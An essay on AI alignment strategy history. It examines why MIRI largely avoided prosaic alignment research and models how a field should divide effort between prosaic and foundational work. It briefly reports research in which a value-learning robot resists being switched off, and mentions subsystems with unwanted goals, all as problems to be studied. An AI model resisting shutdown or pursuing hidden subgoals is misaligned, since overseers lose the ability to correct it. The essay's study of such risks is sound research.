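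Looking back on 2017, MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS. It still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. The researchers working on them had left on good terms for other projects. Taylor published her own explanation of why she had stopped working on the agenda. Bensinger later confirmed a commenter's impression that MIRI had never done much of the work because the key researchers left. He added that MIRI's researchers still looked at the problems periodically but mostly didn't find them tractable enough for a heavy focus.

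These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for MIRI's priorities. If a program ends because three people leave, the organization may still want the work done. MIRI could have looked for replacements, and in 2017 it began hiring software engineers, particularly ones with machine learning experience, but mostly for other work.

In 2017, MIRI began to explore new research directions. It kept them private because it was unsure whether the results might help others build AGI sooner. In its 2018 update, MIRI described one of them as a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. It wanted these foundations to be transparent and easy to align from the start.

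Although this work involved code and experiments, its aim was close to the opposite of prosaic alignment's. Christiano wanted to align whatever AI worked best, while MIRI wanted to replace the process that made such systems hard to understand.

In December 2017, MIRI explained its reasoning to donors by working backward from a good outcome. The most likely path it saw ended with a careful project building a limited AGI and using it for a few engineering tasks, enough to end the period of greatest danger. MIRI argued that to do this safely, the developers would have to know what problem each part of their system was working on and how the parts interacted, which would be possible only if leading researchers had steered toward designs that allowed it. MIRI aimed its own research at steering the field toward such designs. It did not expect that people could build most kinds of AGI first and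 then align them without a delay of several years.

MIRI did some work on learning systems. In 2017 it held workshops on AAMLS and on Christiano's research agenda, and was collaborating with DeepMind on a project. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, studied a family of proposals in which a robot learns its user's values, and showed how such a robot might still resist being switched off if its designers had made a mistake about those values. MIRI also began to study the problem Taylor had described of subsystems with unwanted goals, which it called subsystem alignment. A network trained by gradient descent might well have this problem.

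An expanded version of agent foundations also remained a major focus at MIRI. Nobody outside MIRI can say exactly how its staff divided their time, because MIRI kept so many of its results private that its publications are a poor guide.

### Whether the rest of the field neglected it too

Before 2016, researchers elsewhere did little of the prosaic alignment work that MIRI had chosen not to do. Most AI researchers did not work on alignment at all, and few of those who did chose the prosaic kind. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, was the most prominent attempt to define safety problems for machine learning researchers, and it appeared only in June 2016.

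Doubt about deep learning can't easily explain this wider neglect, since many of the people involved used neural networks every day and expected to keep improving them. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, most researchers found the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous at least somewhat plausible, but doubted that work on the problem was especially valuable yet. Someone who is sure that AGI will eventually come from deep learning can still hold this view if they think AGI is far away or that engineers will deal with the problem when they meet it.

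Funding began to arrive in 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. A commenter on MIRI's fundraiser compared this with the foundation's grants of $5.5 million for a new center at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1.1 million to the Future of Life Institute. The Berkeley grant, which was meant to last several years, was more than three times MIRI's budget for the year. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Later that year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million, also over three years, largely because a reviewer was impressed by MIRI's work on logical uncertainty.

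These amounts do not measure spending on prosaic alignment. OpenAI worked mainly on making AI more capable, and its safety team was a small part of the company. The Berkeley center, led by Stuart Russell, studied machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behavior, and much of that theory would apply to any AI design. Still, OpenAI, a laboratory committed to deep learning, received more of the new money than MIRI or any other recipient.

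The same commenter lost a $1,000 bet with the researcher Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favorable than its critical 2016 one. The foundation funded both MIRI and work on machine learning, and its opinion of MIRI's research improved as the new money arrived, so giving up on MIRI was not its reason for funding machine learning.

Research on learning systems grew along with the funding. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained a program on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its behavior. The same year, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a person block a program's disastrous moves while it learned Atari games, then trained a second program to take over the blocking. They concluded that the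 method would not scale to more complex settings. In November, DeepMind released a set of small test environments for safety problems.

How much of this work counts as prosaic alignment depends on the definition. Under a broad definition, which includes any work on making learning systems safer, the field had an active research program by the end of 2017. Christiano used a narrower definition because he wanted methods that would keep working when engineers scaled the system up to AGI. A technique that stops an Atari program from making fatal moves might be useless for a system that plans better than its overseers. Under Christiano's definition, only a few people were working on the problem even at the end of 2017.

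Publication counts have a similar problem. MIRI listed the 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" among the publications of its research fellows and associates. The paper is about reinforcement learning programs that do not learn to avoid interruption. One of its two authors worked at DeepMind, and the other did most of his work at the Oxford institute. Someone counting papers could credit it to any of the three organizations and classify its agenda as either prosaic or foundational.

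It is fairly clear that the field as a whole neglected prosaic alignment until 2016 and neglected it much less afterward, when OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities took up at least the broad version. MIRI was then increasingly unusual in neglecting it. Because others were working on prosaic alignment, MIRI's specialization is easier to defend in 2018 than in 2014. This history also means that MIRI's beliefs about deep learning cannot be the main explanation for what the field did, although they may explain MIRI's own choices.

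MIRI expected, to some extent, that others would help. In a note to his 2016 appeal, Soares distinguished between getting AI into an "alignable" region of designs and getting from there to a system that is aligned well enough. He expected the wider research community to be better suited to the second task. But he doubted that systems like those of 2016 were in the alignable region at all, so this was not a plan to leave prosaic alignment to others.

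### What MIRI's staff believed about deep learning

Yudkowsky's early writing expresses doubt about neural networks and also gives a different reason to avoid them. In a 2008 blog post, he complained that people still advertised neural networks as revolutionary even though they had not produced real AI in thirty years. He added that this record alone did not justify any particular conclusion. In a comment on the post, he wrote that he was no fan of "neurons". He rejected symbolic AI more firmly, saying that its usual systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

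In a paper from the same year, he objected to neural networks because they were opaque. A user can't see how a network makes its decisions, and he thought this would be hard to change because the people who developed the technique had not been thinking about long-term safety. He feared that the field would end up with powerful, mature techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one, and that people would then have to redo thirty years of work, a fear that makes sense only if opaque techniques might succeed.

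MIRI's leaders took that possibility seriously before they published their first agenda. In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed strategy with people from the organization that became Open Philanthropy. He said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). He thought someone who cared about safety would build a very different AI, just as engineers design the software that flies aircraft differently from the start because they need guarantees about its behavior.

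This is unusually good evidence about motive because Muehlhauser was speaking before deep learning's most famous successes, so he was not defending MIRI against a charge of having missed them. He expected machine learning to be part of the fastest route and still thought it was the wrong way to build a safe system. However, he didn't predict that deep learning alone would be enough, and neural networks might play only a small part in a kluge of many techniques.

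Yudkowsky also raised an objection about learning systems that did not depend on deep learning failing. In March 2016, he replied to a suggestion that if researchers could turn alignment problems into learning problems, they could run experiments to find out how hard the problems were. Yudkowsky (2016), in *To the extent we can set*, was nervous about whether anyone could settle the disagreement before a mistake would be fatal. If simple learning systems behaved badly, an optimist might say that better prediction would fix the problem. Even if the optimist were right, Yudkowsky was not sure the world would last until prediction improved enough.

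That autumn, Soares told donors that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless people developed approaches more principled than the machine learning of the day. He called this one of the sources of disagreement with Open Philanthropy. MIRI had therefore publicly given infeasibility as a reason about two months before Christiano published his essay making the case for prosaic alignment.

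AlphaGo then changed what MIRI's researchers expected. In its April 2017 update, MIRI wrote that existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when DeepMind scaled them up to professional Go. Within months, the program had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many major breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other domains. On average, its researchers thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, though they disagreed about dates and together still gave a medium-to-high probability to no AGI by then. They also gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with the machine learning of the time.

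This update is better evidence of MIRI's earlier views than anyone's memory of them. If AlphaGo made it seem more likely that AGI would need few breakthroughs, MIRI's researchers must have expected more obstacles before. So some doubt about the power of existing methods was part of their thinking when they chose their first agenda.

Yudkowsky was not fully persuaded by language models either. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he called OpenAI's GPT models some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of them. He thought Amodei's views were close to Christiano's. But he did not believe that developers could enlarge the design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and get a system equivalent to a person. Ngo asked whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015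 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any and said he did not expect to be able to predict this.

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he had not thought adding more layers to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT, would lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected the approach to go, and he agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. In a talk that year, he guessed that building AI smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

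Bensinger gave the fullest short account of MIRI's position in an online exchange with a critic who said that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. He agreed in two ways. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky did not predict that neural networks would be so important, and expected approaches that were neither symbolic nor based on neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also thought that people could not align the deep learning of the time, so it looked for approaches that they could align. Bensinger said that MIRI was still as pessimistic as ever about aligning deep networks, but had been wrong about how far neural networks would go.

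### The dispute over symbolic AI

Some of Yudkowsky's critics make the stronger claim that, as late as 2015 or 2016, he expected symbolic AI rather than deep learning to produce AGI. If true, this would suggest that he badly misread the field just when MIRI was choosing its research, and that he later changed his mind without explaining why.

The evidence for this claim is poor. It came from one person's memory of exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger in a Facebook group, which the person repeated in several online discussions. Others replied by pointing to Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about a computer the size of the moon. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old comments, the person added notes to the discussions saying they had misremembered important details and asking readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

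We should therefore not rely on the claim. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Yudkowsky rejected symbolic AI, expected some better-understood method to do more than neural networks, and underestimated neural networks. Many techniques are neither deep learning nor symbolic AI, such as programs that reason explicitly with probabilities, and his views fit somewhere among them.

In the same 2025 debate, a MIRI employee, speaking for himself, said that Yudkowsky's conclusion never depended on the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI. In his account, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, but thought that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to make safe, and that deep learning only made this worse because nobody designs what goes on inside the network.

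Critics replied that a claim about how a machine will behave has to depend on how the machine works. For example, networks that learn from human writing might absorb human values and ways of thinking, which a program designed from scratch would not. This objection concerns how dangerous deep learning is, and the employee may or may not have answered it adequately. The important part of his statement for research priorities is its exception. He said that the architecture did not matter much to the outcome, except insofar as some architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all.

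MIRI's research was largely an attempt to find such an architecture, or the theory behind one. Yudkowsky could have judged whether AGI would be dangerous without considering whether it would come from deep learning or another method, but MIRI had to consider this when it decided what to study.

### How much of the choice doubt explains

Doubt about deep learning and pessimism about aligning it can lead to the same decision. Suppose the value of an hour of work on prosaic alignment is the chance that deep learning leads to AGI multiplied by the chance that people can align the result in time. A researcher who gives deep learning a 10 percent chance and alignment a 50 percent chance gets 5 percent. So does a researcher who is certain that deep learning will succeed but gives alignment only a 5 percent chance. If both would rather work on foundations, we can't tell from their choice which belief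 led to it.

They should respond differently to news, though. If the first researcher raises her credence in deep learning from 10 to 30 percent, her product triples to 15 percent, which may well change her priorities. The second researcher was already certain of deep learning, so the same news doesn't change his product. If a third researcher starts with a 10 percent credence in deep learning and a 5 percent chance of alignment, the news raises his product from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and he may not change his plans.

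AlphaGo was news of this kind for MIRI, and in April 2017 MIRI reported two changes in its views, one about dates and one about methods, that both favored prosaic alignment. If doubt about deep learning had been the main reason MIRI did so little prosaic alignment research, we would expect it to have done more afterward. It did less, and by 2018 it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. This fits the third researcher much better than the first.

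The departure of the AAMLS researchers complicates the comparison, because it could explain why the program shrank even if MIRI's leaders had wanted it to grow. But it does not explain why they spent their new money looking for a replacement for gradient descent. Their December 2017 strategy explains that choice, because it rested on the view that most kinds of AGI would be too hard to align after the fact. MIRI's staff had been giving versions of this explanation since 2008, which counts against the suspicion that they adopted it to excuse a failed forecast.

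Doubt about scaling did play a part, because a replacement for gradient descent is worth looking for only while there is still time for it to be adopted. Yudkowsky had doubts about scaling until at least 2021, and they made the search for a different foundation look less hopeless. But Bensinger said that MIRI had expected the search to fail and had thought it worth trying because success would matter so much.

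## How much effort a given degree of doubt warrants

Suppose that in late 2016 a researcher put the chance of prosaic AGI at 14 percent, and that this doubt was her only objection to prosaic alignment. She might have concluded that the field should give it no effort, 14 percent of its effort, or nearly half. Each answer can be right, depending mostly on how quickly the returns on additional work diminish and how much of the work would still be useful if a different kind of AGI arrived.

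A simple model illustrates how much effort a given degree of doubt warrants. The model is ours and its numbers are invented. Nobody in the debate used it, though parts of it come from earlier writing on how to time and divide research. It splits the field into two lines of research, prosaic alignment and foundational research. We first assume that prosaic alignment is useful only if AGI is prosaic, and foundational research only if it is not. MIRI intended its theories to hold for any design, so it would have rejected this assumption, which we drop later.

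### Why diminishing returns lead to hedging

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the value of extra work on a problem by multiplying three quantities. Importance is the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 percent increase in work would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more hour increases the total work, so it halves when the total doubles. If we are unsure whether the problem will arise, we also multiply by the probability that it will.

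Dividing effort between two lines of research requires more than these definitions. We also need to know how returns change as work accumulates. Let *s* be the share of effort that goes to prosaic alignment, so that 1 − *s* goes to foundations.

If returns are linear, the thousandth hour of work achieves as much as the first. Let *a* be the expected value of putting all effort into prosaic alignment, *b* the expected value of putting it all into foundations, and *s* the share that goes to prosaic alignment. The total expected value is then *as* + *b*(1 − *s*), or *b* + (*a* − *b*)*s*, which is highest at *s* = 1 if *a* is greater than *b* and at *s* = 0 if *b* is greater. The field should therefore put everything into the better line of work. If the two lines differ only in probability, prosaic alignment should get no effort whether the chance of prosaic AGI is 14 percent or 49 percent.

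Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the work on a line achieves the same amount. Let *A* be the probability that prosaic alignment is relevant, multiplied by its importance and its tractability, and let *B* be the same product for foundations. Apart from a constant, the expected value is *A* ln *s* + *B* ln(1 − *s*). Moving a little effort into prosaic alignment gains *A*/*s* per unit and loses *B*/(1 − *s*). At the best division the two are equal, since otherwise the field could do better by moving someone. Solving *A*/*s* = *B*/(1 − *s*) gives

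*s* = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Each line of research thus gets a share of the effort proportional to its probability × importance × tractability. If the lines differ only in probability, one with a 14 percent probability gets 14 percent of the effort.

Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. Investors often give up some expected profit to avoid ruin, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a philanthropist has no similar reason to fear achieving nothing. In the logarithmic case, dividing the field's effort raises the expected value because the first hours on each line achieve the most.

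Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a problem that people solve completely once their total work reaches some threshold, and not at all before. People who cannot estimate the threshold even to the nearest power of ten should spread their probability about evenly over the powers of ten.

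Suppose alignment might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years. Going from 100 to 1,000 then gives a one-in-three chance of solving it, as does going from 1,000 to 10,000, and each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Judged from the start, the thousandth researcher-year has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being the one that solves the problem, and the ten-thousandth has a tenth of that. Cotton-Barratt noted that this rule of equal gains per doubling fails when people know more about the problem than such a range. For instance, if part of the task is routine and will certainly take 1,000 units of work, the first few hundred units cannot finish the task.

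Cotton-Barratt also argued that a field made up of many different problems should have roughly logarithmic returns, because people tend to solve the easiest ones first. His example, in his essay on research fields, was new drugs in the United States, whose number had grown only about linearly with time while the resources going into them had grown exponentially.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, and a 50 percent chance of being prosaic if it does. Suppose also that the chance of it being prosaic falls to 10 percent if it arrives later, because people will have had more time to discover something else. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14 percent. If returns to effort are logarithmic and everything else is equal, prosaic alignment should get 14 percent of the effort, or seven people in a field of 50.

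Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years. If early AGI counts ten times as much, the weights become:

- prosaic AGI: 10 × 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.59
- other AGI: 10 × 0.05 + 0.81 = 1.31

The prosaic share is 0.59 ÷ 1.90, or 31 percent, which is 15 or 16 people out of 50. (The earlier table of Christiano's timing argument gave 29 percent because it assumed a 10 percent overall chance of prosaic AGI.)

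Small departures from the best division make little difference. In this example, a field that gave prosaic alignment 20 percent of its effort would need only about 3 percent more people to match the expected value of a field that gave it 31 percent. At 5 percent, it would need 41 percent more people, and at 1 percent, about 2.3 times as many. The model is therefore of little use for deciding whether the right share was 20 or 40 percent, but under these assumptions, neglecting prosaic alignment almost completely was a serious mistake.

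Christiano based his factor of ten on diminishing returns over time, and the logarithmic model also includes diminishing returns, so combining them could count the same effect twice. We can check for this by modeling future work explicitly. Suppose today's researchers supply one unit of work. If AGI comes late, later researchers supply nine more, all of it in the right line of research because they can see by then which kind of AGI is coming. We give early AGI no extra weight. Today's researchers then do best to put 33 percent of their work into prosaic alignment, close to the earlier answer. Early AGI matters more in this version only because fewer people will have worked on the problem before it arrives.

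Someone who included the later researchers and also multiplied early AGI by ten would get 48 percent, which is too high. Raising the 31 percent because few people work on prosaic alignment would be a similar mistake. The formula already accounts for the small number of people, since the gain from another hour is *A*/*s*, which is large when *s* is small.

### Early work and late work

Christiano was not the first to argue that people should give extra weight to AI that comes early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI in the five decades after that. Many people will be able to work on the late case, but only people alive and working now can do anything about the early one. He multiplied three ratios, each comparing early AI with late AI, and asked researchers at his institute to estimate them:

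| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How likely early AI is, compared with late AI | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How well people can tell today what work will be useful for it | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| How much more work the late problem will get in total | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the early case was much less likely. The last row is essentially Christiano's factor of ten, and it comes from guesses that five people made without discussion.

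Cotton-Barratt also tried a model with the opposite bias, in which work done today attracts more people, so that a 1 percent increase now is still a 1 percent increase decades later. The value of an hour then depends on how much work people have already done on each case, not on the total they will eventually do. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work. Multiplying this by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

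His direct model implies that an hour is 15 times as valuable if AI comes early (1.5 × 10), which gives a prosaic share of 35 percent in the worked example. His growth model implies a factor of three and a share of 20 percent. The extreme estimates in the last row of the table, 1.4 and 30, give shares of 15 and 41 percent. The share cannot exceed 50 percent, however large the factor, because only half of early AGI is prosaic in this example.

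Resources did grow quickly in the following years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that funding in the effective altruism movement, an important source of money for alignment research, grew by 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. That is more than a sixfold increase, though much of the money was for other causes.

Cotton-Barratt thought that people preparing for early AI might make assumptions about what kind of AI would arise, so that they would at least solve some cases. People with more time might prefer a more comprehensive approach. This resembles the choice between prosaic alignment and agent foundations. He suggested separate efforts for the early and late cases instead of one strategy for both.

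He also saw why people might avoid preparing for AI to come soon even if they accepted the calculation. If AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, it very likely won't, and people will usually look back and think the chance had been practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on research that will very likely seem like a waste afterward.

A year earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had emphasized reasons to wait, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. The main one, which he called nearsightedness, is that someone who works on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong way of addressing it, or do by hand what later tools will make easy. Surveys at the time suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he thought it quite plausible that specific research done so early was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later. But he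 thought an hour spent attracting people to the field, or correcting its direction, might be worth ten times as much if spent early.

Ord's argument lowers the share of research effort that should go to prosaic rather than foundational work only if nearsightedness reduces the value of prosaic work more. If it makes both a tenth as valuable, *A* and *B* both fall tenfold, and *A*/(*A* + *B*) stays the same. The argument then affects how many people should do either kind of research instead of training and recruiting others. Prosaic alignment plausibly suffers more if AGI comes late, since it assumes a particular kind of design. But foundational researchers could also choose the wrong concepts, and if AGI came early, prosaic researchers would have had a good idea of the system they were preparing for.

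The other considerations in Ord's essay favor different lines of research. Some research takes a long series of steps, and adding researchers late doesn't shorten it much. This favors starting early on foundational theory, which may need many such steps, although Ord was less certain of this consideration than the others. He also thought early research could be worthwhile if it made the subject credible enough in academia to attract many more people. Prosaic alignment had an advantage here because it suited machine learning researchers.

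### Tractability and the shape of returns

A researcher who thinks prosaic alignment is less tractable than foundational work would also give it a smaller share. In the weighted example, the share falls below 5 percent only if each doubling of foundational work achieves about 8.6 times as much as each doubling of prosaic work. Without the extra weight on early AGI, the threshold is about 3.1 times as much.

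To justify giving prosaic alignment a smaller share of effort, a pessimist has to believe that doubling the effort would do little to improve the chance of success. Believing that the work is slow isn't enough. Suppose that every stage of prosaic alignment takes five times as many hours as the matching stage of foundational research. If returns are strictly logarithmic, each doubling of the hours still brings the same progress, so the shares do not change.

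Many people at MIRI believed something like this about prosaic alignment. But to justify a factor of 8.6, they also had to be much more hopeful about foundational work. If doubling the work on prosaic alignment adds 1 percentage point to the chance of aligning prosaic AGI, and doubling foundational work adds 9 points to the chance of aligning another kind, the factor is nine. If doubling foundational work adds only 2 points, the factor is two, and prosaic alignment still gets about 18 percent of the effort. MIRI's pessimism about its own search for a better foundation therefore weakens the case for a very small prosaic share, because a group that thinks every approach will probably fail can't use tractability as a reason to prefer one of them.

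Logarithmic returns may also be the wrong assumption for such a young field. Cotton-Barratt cited research by Roland Wagner-Döbler comparing the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was roughly logarithmic in mature fields, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of the total. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

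Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so they favor the stronger line more. The expected value is *A*√*s* + *B*√(1 − *s*), which is highest when each line's share of effort is proportional to the square of its weight. A 14 percent chance of prosaic AGI then justifies only 2.6 percent of the effort (0.14² ÷ (0.14² + 0.86²)). With the weights of 0.59 and 1.31, the share is 17 percent. Even that may be too high, because under square-root returns, a further hour is only about 3.2 times less valuable in a field where ten times as much work has been done. If the factor of ten came from a tenfold difference in work, it should be 3.2 instead, and the share falls to about 6 percent.

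A researcher in 2016 could have defended giving prosaic alignment a small share of effort by pointing out that alignment was a new field. The main line of research in a new field may offer so many good problems that researchers have little reason to hedge yet. This is a better argument than the technical failings of neural networks, but it weakens as the field grows. It also requires her to accept that plenty of easy progress remained in each line of research, which fits badly with choosing the problems that people understood least.

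### How transfer changes the answer

So far, each line of research has been useless for the other kind of AGI. Suppose instead that some work transfers, so that an hour on one line counts as 0.3 of an hour if the other kind arrives. If only prosaic work transfers, the expected value is 0.59 ln *s* + 1.31 ln(1 − *s* + 0.3*s*). If only foundational work transfers, it is 0.59 ln(*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)) + 1.31 ln(1 − *s*). Finding the best *s* in each case gives very different shares:

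| What transfers | Best share for prosaic alignment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| 30% of prosaic work | 44% |
| 30% of foundational work | 1.5% |
| 30% of both | 15% |

The probabilities are the same in every row, so two people who agreed completely about deep learning could disagree about whether prosaic alignment deserved almost half of the effort or almost none.

Transfer has such a large effect because most of a hedge's value comes from its first few hours. When nothing transfers, a field that works only on foundations has no preparation for prosaic AGI, so the first researcher to switch achieves far more than the field loses. When 30 percent of foundational work transfers, the same field already has the equivalent of 30 percent of its effort preparing for prosaic AGI. The first switch then gains 0.59 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.38 per unit of effort, and loses 1.31, so hedging adds almost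 nothing. If slightly more than 31 percent transfers, the best prosaic share is zero. Without the extra weight on early AGI, this happens at 14 percent.

MIRI could therefore have defended doing no prosaic alignment even while taking deep learning seriously. If a third of its theoretical work had also helped with neural networks, that work would have doubled as a hedge against prosaic AGI. Christiano expected transfer in the other direction, from prosaic work to other kinds of AGI. If at least 69 percent of prosaic work transferred and foundational work did not, doing only prosaic alignment would be best, even with a 14 percent chance of prosaic AGI.

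Nobody in 2016 knew these percentages, and being unsure about transfer is a reason to hedge. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that 30 percent of foundational work transfers and that none does, for an average of 15 percent. If she were certain of 15 percent, the best prosaic share would be 19 percent, but her uncertainty raises it to about 23 percent. The share rises because prosaic AGI might arrive and all of the field's theory might turn out to be useless, which is when a few people working on prosaic alignment would achieve the most. MIRI's hope that its theory would transfer justified a small prosaic share only to the extent that MIRI was confident in that hope.

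### What one organization should do

The model's shares of effort apply to the whole field. An organization within it should ask which line of research would benefit most from one more person, given what everyone else is doing. Usually this means working on only one.

A hypothetical field of 100 people has a target of 31 working on prosaic alignment, and one institute employs ten of the 100. If 40 of the other 90 already work on prosaic alignment, the field is above its target and the institute should do none. If only five do, all ten of its people should work on it. The institute should divide its staff only if more than 21 but fewer than 31 of the others work on prosaic alignment, because then some of its people can close the gap and the rest are free for other work.

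Open Philanthropy's policy of "worldview diversification" makes the same distinction between large and small actors. In the essay that explained it, Karnofsky guessed that once a funder was already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a cause like the risks of advanced AI, spending ten times as much might achieve only twice as much. He imagined ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a standard budget achieves 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 in each of the others, putting all ten budgets into the best cause achieves 10 units, while giving one to each cause achieves 14.

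Karnofsky recommended dividing money among causes for large funders that thought several causes were plausible. He did not recommend it for someone giving even $100,000 a year, who would not use up the best opportunities in any cause, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better. The argument also requires the causes to be fairly close in value. If the best one were 20 times as good as the others, concentrating on it would achieve 40 units, compared with 29 from dividing the money.

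Karnofsky also gave an argument based on fairness. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would put some money into the others' causes. His follow-up, *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), proposed dividing money among "buckets" according to the funder's credence in each worldview, the total value at stake and agreements of this kind. Credence and value at stake correspond closely to probability and importance in the model. The agreements matter less for alignment, because Christiano and MIRI mostly wanted the same outcome and disagreed about how to reach it.

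MIRI's best choice changed as the rest of the field grew. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people worked on alignment in 2016, seven of them at MIRI, and that three of the other 13 worked on prosaic alignment. A target of 31 percent is about six people, so MIRI should have supplied about three of its seven people. That is close to the half of its effort that it had planned for its machine learning agenda. With a target of 14 percent, the three people elsewhere would have been enough. Now suppose that by 2018 the field had 60 people, with 25 outside MIRI working on prosaic alignment. The 31 percent target is then about 19 people, so MIRI should have supplied nobody.

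These head counts are invented, and the result for 2018 depends on whether other people's research was the right kind. If most of the 25 were making present systems safer with methods that would fail on AGI, the field might still have been below its target. Someone using Christiano's narrow definition of prosaic alignment could accept the calculation and still conclude that MIRI should have done more.

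Comparative advantage gives MIRI a further reason to specialize. Suppose one of its mathematicians would be 30 percent as productive on prosaic alignment as a typical researcher in that area, but fully productive on foundations. With the weights of 0.59 and 1.31, she should switch only if less than about 12 percent of the field's work is on prosaic alignment. Without the extra weight on early AGI, the threshold is about 5 percent. If the share is between 12 and 31 percent, the field needs more prosaic alignment work, but someone else should do it, such as a machine learning researcher who would otherwise not work on alignment.

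This weakens the criticism of MIRI more than it weakens Christiano's case for the field. It also doesn't settle whom MIRI should have hired. An organization that hires mathematicians for several years will have a comparative advantage in mathematics, but it could have hired other people. After MIRI's budget grew in 2017, the skills of its existing staff were a weaker justification for the whole institute's direction.

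Donors had to make a similar choice. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a post from MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, lists Cotton-Barratt's evaluation among its outside endorsements. He had decided to donate to MIRI although he did not fully endorse its work and wasn't convinced that its agenda, or anyone else's, was what alignment would need. He thought additional support for MIRI's work had become more valuable because research connected to mainstream machine learning was growing quickly, making MIRI's work a much smaller part of the total. He also thought other research was short of people while MIRI was short of money. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times more attractive to a donor than to someone deciding where to work. His donation was consistent with wanting the field to do more prosaic alignment, and he said he would have liked more people to work on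 Christiano's agenda but knew of no way to fund that directly.

This reasoning causes a problem if every organization applies it alone. If five groups notice that the field is ten people short on prosaic alignment, and each moves ten people, the field ends up with 40 too many. If each group expects the others to act, none of them moves anyone. A funder that supports several groups can avoid some of these mistakes because it can see and influence more of the field.

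### What the model leaves out

The model fixes the division of effort at the start, but a real field can change it as researchers learn more. Suppose the chance that early AGI is prosaic rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance for late AGI rises from 10 to 40 percent. If early AGI still counts ten times as much as late AGI, the best share of effort for prosaic alignment rises from 31 to 61 percent. AlphaGo and the later language models were news of roughly this kind, and researchers should want to be able to respond to it.

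The chance of such news matters in advance because a field can't wait for it and then change research areas instantly. A mathematician may need a few years to become a good machine learning researcher, and a new team needs experienced people to train the others. If a field has two people on prosaic alignment and can double that number each year, it takes four years to reach 32, which is more than a quarter of the 15 years in the early case. Karnofsky made a similar point about Open Philanthropy, which built up staff in several causes partly so that it could expand quickly if its views changed. This is a reason to keep at least a small team on a line of research that currently looks unpromising.

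The need to retrain can also be a reason for researchers not to switch. A field that changed direction after every impressive result would lose much of its time to learning new skills. If the best share of effort to put into prosaic alignment has risen only from 31 to 35 percent, the gain from switching is too small to justify interrupting anyone's work, and the field can adjust by hiring new people.

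Researchers also learn how tractable a problem is by working on it. A few people who spend two years on prosaic alignment may find that it is much easier than it looked, or discover the kind of obstruction Christiano was looking for. The field can then revise the tractability figures and divide its later effort better. The same applies to work on foundations. The first few researchers on each line are therefore more valuable than they appear in the model, but this effect adds little to the value of the hundredth.

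Other considerations favor concentrating effort on one line of research. One person working alone on a new subject has nobody to check their ideas, so returns may increase at first and diminish only after a group has formed. In a field of 15, a 14 percent share is two people, who might achieve less than a seventh of what the whole field could. An alignment method may also be useless until it is complete. In that case, if either line needs 50 researcher-years and the field will have only 60 before AGI arrives, dividing the time equally would finish neither, and the best plan would be to put everything into the more likely line. But returns are closer to logarithmic when nobody knows the required effort to within a factor of ten, which was closer to the situation in 2016.

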